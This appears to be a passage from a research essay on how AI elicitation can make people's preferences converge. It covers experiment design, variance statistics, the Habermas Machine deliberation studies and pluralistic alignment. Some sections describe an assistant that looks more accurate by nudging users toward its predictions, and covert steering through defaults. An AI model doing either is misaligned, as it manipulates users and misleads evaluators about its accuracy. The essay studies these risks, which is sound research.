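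Asking the same way each time also repeats errors that come from habit. Someone who uses only the top of a rating scale will do so again. Alwin therefore recommends asking people about several subjects, using several methods for each. In one survey he describes, people rated their home, their standard of living and their life as a whole on three different scales. If habits with a rating scale have a variance of 1 and true preferences a variance of 4, two answers on that scale will have a covariance of 5. An answer on the scale and a choice between actual trips will have a covariance of 4, provided the same habit doesn't affect both. Some habits may affect both. For example, people who want to seem cultured may overstate their love of museums with either method.

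### Accuracy after the conversation

Developers usually judge an elicitation method by how well it predicts what people say next, as Li and colleagues did with GATE. But a system can also do well on this test by making people more predictable, so the test can't show whether the system influenced them.

Suppose a system predicts $t$ for someone who wants $x$, and the conversation moves the person a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to $t$. The squared error falls from $(x-t)^2$ to

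$$(1-\lambda)^2(x-t)^2$$

If an assistant predicts 5 hours for all five holidaymakers and then moves each person's preference halfway toward 5, its average squared error falls from 13.6 to 3.4. By that measure it would appear four times as accurate, even though it had learned nothing about any of them.

One remedy is to test the system on answers people gave before they used it. Each person could answer a random half of the test questions before the session and the rest afterwards, and the system would predict both sets. If it predicts the later answers better, and the gap is wider than for people who filled in an ordinary survey, the system may have influenced them. The gap may also arise because the conversation helped people answer more consistently, so researchers would need the repeated measures as well. The earlier answers also can't reflect changes people made for good reasons, such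 as news of a heatwave.

### A full experiment

No study so far combines all these safeguards. An experiment on travel assistants that did so might run as follows:

1. Two weeks before the session, everyone answers half the test questions, once on a rating form and once by choosing between trips.
2. The researchers randomly assign people to a neutral survey, a human interviewer, one of several AI assistants, or one of the same assistants with its suggestions switched off. In this last version, the AI still asks questions but offers no examples, defaults or lists of options.
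3. Straight after the session, everyone answers the other half of the questions on the same two neutral instruments, without AI.
4. A month later, everyone answers again without AI, on an instrument they haven't seen before, such as dividing a fixed budget among activities.
5. Everyone then gets a travel voucher and spends it on an ordinary booking site with no assistant.

Every group needs the same neutral instruments, because otherwise a difference in spread could come from how the researchers measured it. The version without suggestions separates the effect of the questions from the effect of the examples and options. If spread falls only when suggestions are on, developers know to change the examples and options. If it falls in both versions, the questions may be responsible.

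*Can AI interview?* (2026) compared AI and human interviewers in text chats with 41 people and found no clear difference in how specific or relevant the answers were. But the AI asked many more questions per interview, so a travel experiment would have to fix the number of questions or the length of each interview. It would also need many human interviewers to separate the variance that interviewers add from the variance between the people interviewed.

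Using several AIs matters because their leanings may differ. If one assistant favours museums and another favours hikes, each could make its own users more alike while the combined group stays as varied as before. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a related design for studying writing, comparing no AI, one general assistant and two assistants with different roles. A travel experiment could add a group that talks to two assistants with different leanings, to test whether this preserves variety. The experiment would need real travellers, because the simulated users in PRISM-X differed so little from one another.

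Dropout could distort the results. If people with unusual tastes found the assistant frustrating and left, those who remained would look more alike. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people found an AI interview more engaging than a standard survey, but many said they would prefer the survey next time. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* warns that a difference in variance can arise from selective dropout or from the measurements themselves, so it should prompt further investigation. One check is to compare the baseline variances of the people in each group who finished.

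The later measurements show how much of an effect lasts. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) suggests a useful way to measure this, as the share of the initial excess similarity that remains in people's final work. For preferences, if variance is 40% below the survey group's straight after the session and 12% below it a month later, 30% of the effect remains. This measure would not have worked in the Value Compass experiment, where no reliable difference in spread appeared until the later task.

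If spread falls on the first test but not in the later answers or the bookings, the assistant has probably changed what people reported, or changed their preferences only briefly. If the bookings also become more alike, the assistant has affected behaviour even without a default in place. Asking people for their reasons would help show whether they had just learned the same useful facts.

### How many people it would take

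Detecting a change in the spread of answers takes far more people than detecting a shift in the average answer. With 50 people per group and normally distributed answers, one group's measured variance has to be about 1.75 times the other's before the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If an assistant makes people more alike, the measured variance with the assistant therefore has to be at most about 0.57 times the variance without it. If the true ratio were 0.57, about half of such experiments would miss the effect. An 80% chance of detection requires a true ratio of about 0.45. Howes and Chapman suggest treating a variance ratio of 1.2 as small, 2.0 as medium and 2.6 as large, so groups of 50 would often miss even a medium effect.

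The usual approximation for normal data gives the number of people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 0.75:

| Conditions | People per group |
|---|---|
| No measurement error | 380 |
| No measurement error, with a baseline that correlates at 0.9 with the final answers | 145 |
| Error makes up half the variance in the comparison group, no baseline | 1,760 |

By comparison, about 64 people per group would be enough to detect a shift of half a standard deviation in the average answer. Measurement error sharply increases the number of people needed because it dilutes the effect. If half of the original variance is error, and the AI removes a quarter of the other half, the observed variance falls by only an eighth. Noisy answers also correlate poorly with the baseline, so the reduction in the second row would disappear. Asking several short questions about each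 preference may therefore improve the experiment more than recruiting more people.

The result of a single trial can be unclear, as a medical example shows. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* (Mills, Higgins and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a trial of online therapy for depression, with 113 people in the therapy group and 97 in the control group at follow-up. The variance of depression scores was 31% lower in the therapy group, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two variances ran from 0.47 to 1.0 ($p$ = 0.056). The therapy group also had a lower average score, and the scale stops at zero, which may explain some of the difference in variance.

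Scores like these are often not normally distributed, which can make the standard test of a variance ratio unreliable. The Brown–Forsythe test is safer because it compares how far people's answers are from their group's median.

Mills and colleagues recommend combining trials. Across 11 trials of computer-based therapy, the pooled variance ratio was 0.82 (interval 0.67 to 1.00). Researchers could also pool existing experiments on AI assistants, many of which were designed to measure averages, if the published results included each group's standard deviation and sample size.

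## When convergence is a fault

Suppose the travel experiment finds that people who used an assistant still want more similar holidays a month later, and that measurement error doesn't explain it. Whether anyone should object depends partly on the cause. The same fall in variance could come about in at least three ways:

| Cause | Why travellers' wishes became more alike | What would have prevented it |
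|---|---|---|
| New information | They all learned that a heatwave was coming | A different forecast |
| Deliberation | They heard one another's reasons for planning more or less | Better arguments on the other side |
| Shared default | They all started from the same five-hour plan and came to like it | A different starting plan |

People who converge on a default would have converged on whatever number the developer had chosen. Researchers can check for this by giving some people a default of five hours and others a default of eight. If each group gathers around its own default, the travellers' agreement is weak evidence of what they want from a holiday.

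The cause of convergence doesn't determine whether it is a fault, though. An assistant can mislead people with true facts, for example by telling everyone about the midday heat but not the cool evenings. People in a discussion may give in to the most confident speaker. But a default can serve people well, as when automatic enrolment helps employees who had been meaning to save.

Whether convergence is a fault also depends on whether people need to agree. Five friends sharing a car need one itinerary, so they benefit from wanting similar things, while strangers could each have had their own. Some convergence harms nobody, such as most programmers on Kaggle setting their random seed to 42.

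### An AI that helps groups agree

AI-mediated deliberation is a harder case, because it mixes people's own reasons with an AI's wording. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system they called the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. It works with groups of about five people, who never talk to one another directly:

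1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines these predictions to select the best.
3. The members rank the selected statements and write critiques of the winner.
4. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the members rank those too.

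The experiments had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, though the mediators were trained participants, not professionals.

The researchers measured division by asking people before and after the session whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". A group's score was the difference between the share that agreed and the share that disagreed, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and unanimity scores 100. The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first of the three main sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. If nobody is neutral, a score of $A$, written as a fraction, corresponds to a variance of $(1-A^2)/4$, so when a group goes from 3–2 to 4–1, its variance falls from 0.24 to 0.16.

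Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups became no less divided, so knowing what the others thought was evidently not enough. In an exploratory analysis, statements by human mediators had a similar effect to the machine's when the group preferred them, which suggests the cause may be mediation in general.

It is less clear whether people changed their positions because of the reasons in the statement or because it worked like a default, a single fluent text that was easy to accept. People ranked revised statements higher when the system had seen their critiques than when it hadn't, so the critiques made the statements suit them better, but this doesn't explain why their positions changed. One test would be to give some groups a statement based on a different group's opinions. If their positions moved just as far, the members' own reasons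 would have contributed little to the change.

Groups can become less divided without the population doing so. If one group goes from 3–2 in favour to 5–0, and another from 3–2 against to 5–0 against, both become unanimous but the ten people are still evenly split. Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population, in which every group discussed the same nine questions. On five questions, they found some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction across groups. The shares who agreed give the variance for the whole assembly:

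| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | 0.240 | 0.188 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.250 |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | 0.244 | 0.245 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | 0.177 | 0.128 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | 0.188 | 0.160 |

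The assembly's answers became more alike on three of these questions and slightly less alike on asylum, while the variance on national pride hardly changed. These variances are based only on whether people agreed, so they would not show changes in how strongly people felt.

The researchers also checked whether the AI's own leanings had caused the shifts. Groups whose statements leaned more towards a position were not clearly more likely to move towards it ($p$ = 0.15). But this test compared groups with one another, so it couldn't detect a slant that all the statements shared.

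Other uses of AI in discussion have had different effects. In *DeliberationBench*, the standard deviation of people's views rose by about 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10 after one-to-one conversations with a model, but had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The rise was not clearly different from the control group's ($p$ = 0.07). *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) found that AI facilitators did not significantly change how much groups agreed on how to divide money between charities, but they did influence which charities the groups favoured.

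An AI can also prepare people for a discussion without proposing any answers. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to groups of three to discuss a policy. For seven minutes beforehand, participants watched an unrelated video, wrote about their views, or answered questions from a chatbot told to stay neutral. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme views in a group narrowed by an average of 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after the video, 0.45 after writing and 0.56 after the chatbot. Each fall was statistically clear, but that doesn't show that the three falls differed from one another. The figures also exclude changes made during the preparation, when 30% of participants who used the chatbot changed their rating, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. If those changes moved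 group members further apart, the discussion would have started with a wider gap to close.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be structured to reach consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement without sharing every view in it. A later article by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), warns that optimizing for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements. It also notes that the original system had no special mechanism to make its drafts represent the range of opinions, so group members could vote only among the drafts the model produced.

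### The argument and its objections

These cases suggest an argument for when convergence caused by elicitation is a fault, even if everyone is content with the result. It has three premises:

1. Someone treats people's reports as authority for what those people want.
2. The elicitation procedure made the reports alike without giving people a reason to want the same thing.
3. People did not know about this influence, or did not agree to it.

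A traveller's request for a quiet hotel matters because the traveller is the one who will sleep there. If the request came from the assistant's default, anyone who relies on it is following the developer's choice, presented as the traveller's.

One objection to the first premise is that people often accept a suggestion to save effort, not to report a preference. A traveller who takes the five-hour plan may know that it is only roughly right and not want to answer more questions. This is a good defence of the plan, but not of a company that stores the acceptance as a preference or trains its next model on it. If the records showed whether people had chosen an option or just left the suggestion unchanged, travellers could still save effort and the company would be less likely to mistake their acceptance for a preference.

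The second premise has less force when preferences are weak or people construct them while answering. A traveller who doesn't care which district to stay in has no reason that the default could override. But *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which making a choice changed people's later preferences most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A traveller who picks a district out of indifference may come to prefer it. And if a million indifferent travellers go to the same district, small hotels elsewhere may close, which hurts the people who did care where they stayed.

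One objection to the third premise is that there is no neutral way to ask. Every questionnaire puts its questions in some order and every list leaves something out, and nobody asks respondents to approve these choices. If undisclosed influence were enough to make convergence a fault, most surveys would be at fault too. Neutrality therefore can't be the standard, but procedures still differ in how far they move people, whether they push everyone in the same direction, and how much they disclose. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments, for example, knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they could criticize them.

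*DeliberationBench* offers another answer, which is to judge how people change their views instead of the direction in which they move. It argues that deliberative polls are a good standard because participants hear balanced information and opposing views, and change their minds mainly for reasons they endorse. It acknowledges that experts must still decide what goes into the briefing materials.

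If a company secretly uses a default to steer people and then records the result as their preference, all three premises hold. The second does not hold for news of a heatwave. Neither the second nor the third clearly holds for the Habermas Machine, so the argument doesn't show that it is at fault. The argument would apply if a council kept only the final statements and cited them as what residents had wanted all along. Keeping the original opinions would prevent this.

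### What people say they want from AI

Some people object to AI influence without being asked about it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed statements that 1,500 people in the PRISM dataset wrote about how an AI should behave. A researcher coded each statement for about 50 values, and 18% of people rejected AI that was biased or tried to influence users. Most of the other 82% didn't mention the subject, so we can't conclude that they would accept influence.

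Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of people, while no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted facts even if they were unpopular. A form with a box for "truthful" would record all of them as wanting the same thing, even though they would want different answers to a question about vaccines.

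Other requests conflicted. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, such as refusing to discuss some topics, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them. Many people also set conditions that a choice between two replies can't record, such as that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

People's choices didn't always match what they said they valued. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a sample of 50 PRISM conversations. The model had made factual claims in 12 of them, and nine of those conversations contained at least one error. In two conversations, the user had picked the reply with the most errors. Training on those choices would reward the errors, even if the user had asked for truthfulness.

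The statements have limits as evidence. They averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, and people may not have mentioned things they took for granted. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, with few from the Global South. Two people coding the same statements agreed only moderately, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Respondents were also invited to say how an AI should behave in different contexts, with professional help and storytelling given as examples, so some of the conditions they set may have come from the instructions.

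### Three kinds of pluralistic model

If people want different things, one response is to build models that can reflect the differences. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways to do this. The first takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Suppose someone asks how to spend a free Saturday, and 60% of the population would say a museum and 40% a hike:

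| Form of pluralism | What the model does | What developers need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer, here both the museum and the hike | Which answers people would give, and which of them count as reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from a requested perspective, such as that of a keen hiker | Which perspectives exist, what each implies, and which one this user wants |
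| Distributional | Recommends the museum 60% of the time and the hike 40% | How often a chosen population would give each answer |

Overton pluralism suits advice on questions with no agreed answer, though it can create false balance if developers choose badly which answers count as reasonable. Steerable pluralism includes personalization, but it can produce stereotypes when it relies on broad categories. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a population, for example to test a survey. It is less useful for advising one person, because a hiker might be recommended a museum by chance.

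Elicitation that makes people's answers more alike damages Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism in different ways. If nobody had the chance to choose a spiritual reply to "I'm struggling with a loss", developers may leave that reply out of the Overton window, the range of replies considered reasonable. A steerable model could still write one on request, but there would be no data to show which users to offer it to. Distributional pluralism is the most vulnerable because it copies the proportions of people's answers. If a default has raised the museum's share from 50% to 77%, a perfectly calibrated model will recommend the museum 77% of the time, and testing it on answers from the same survey won't reveal the error.

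No method of training can undo this using the records alone. Let $X$ be what a person wants, $Y$ the record of their answers and $Z$ what the model gives them. If the model has no other information about the person, then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. This is known as the data processing inequality. If a religious user and a secular user leave identical records, nothing calculated from those records can tell them apart.

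Data from other sources can't show which users hold a preference, only how common it is. A values survey might show that 40% of people want spiritual replies, and developers could use this to correct a model's proportions, but they still wouldn't know which users those are. To find out, the system has to ask again with better alternatives. An Overton-pluralistic answer could do this by letting the user see both kinds of reply and pick one, much as negatively correlated sampling does.

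Researchers have begun to train models directly for these forms. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give a range of perspectives. For the distributional form, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two widely used benchmarks, both based on opinion surveys. These benchmarks test whether a model matches the survey, so any convergence the survey caused carries over into the benchmark.

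### Limits on changing people

Since later training can't restore what elicitation has lost, another approach is to limit the influence while it is happening. Kanwal and Tran's proposal, Constructive Alignment, treats people's preferences as something an AI inevitably changes and asks which changes to allow. They start from three assumptions. Preferences have layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, they change over time, and people form them partly through interaction. The AI should try to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that meet five constraints:

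- **Inner coherence:** it should not keep setting a person's short-term wants against their longer-term values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not regret the course of events when looking back.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences should not move too far, or too fast, from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences should not become less accurate.
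- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The constraint on influence resembles the comparisons used to define homogenization. If $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ the AI's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline policy, the total influence has to stay within a budget $B$:

$$\sum_t d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le B$$

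Here $d$ is a measure of distance, and a second limit applies to the distance at each step. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the distance measure, the budget and the baseline open, though they suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline in education. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, because if a company used its previous assistant, a new one with the same leanings would appear to have no influence.

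Reflective endorsement has a different weakness, because it relies on the preferences the person ends up with. In Carroll and colleagues' example, an AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he would then approve of the change. Epistemic integrity should rule out that change if the theories are false, but it would still let an assistant gradually turn a hiker into a museum-goer, since neither taste is a factual error. Only the budget would limit the hiker's change, and nobody has said how large the budget should be.

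None of the five constraints limits how alike people become. Suppose the five holidaymakers, who want 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 hours of planned activity, may each move by at most one hour. If they all move up an hour, the variance stays at 13.6. If everyone except the person in the middle moves an hour towards 5, it falls to 8. Both policies stay within the limit for each person. Kanwal and Tran describe systems with many users as a harder problem that requires controlling how people's preferences develop together.

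Developers could set a minimum variance ratio, requiring the preferences of an assistant's users to stay at least, say, 90% as varied as those of a comparison group. The comparison group would need the same facts. Otherwise, a useful heatwave warning given only to the assistant's users could make their preferences similar enough to break the rule.
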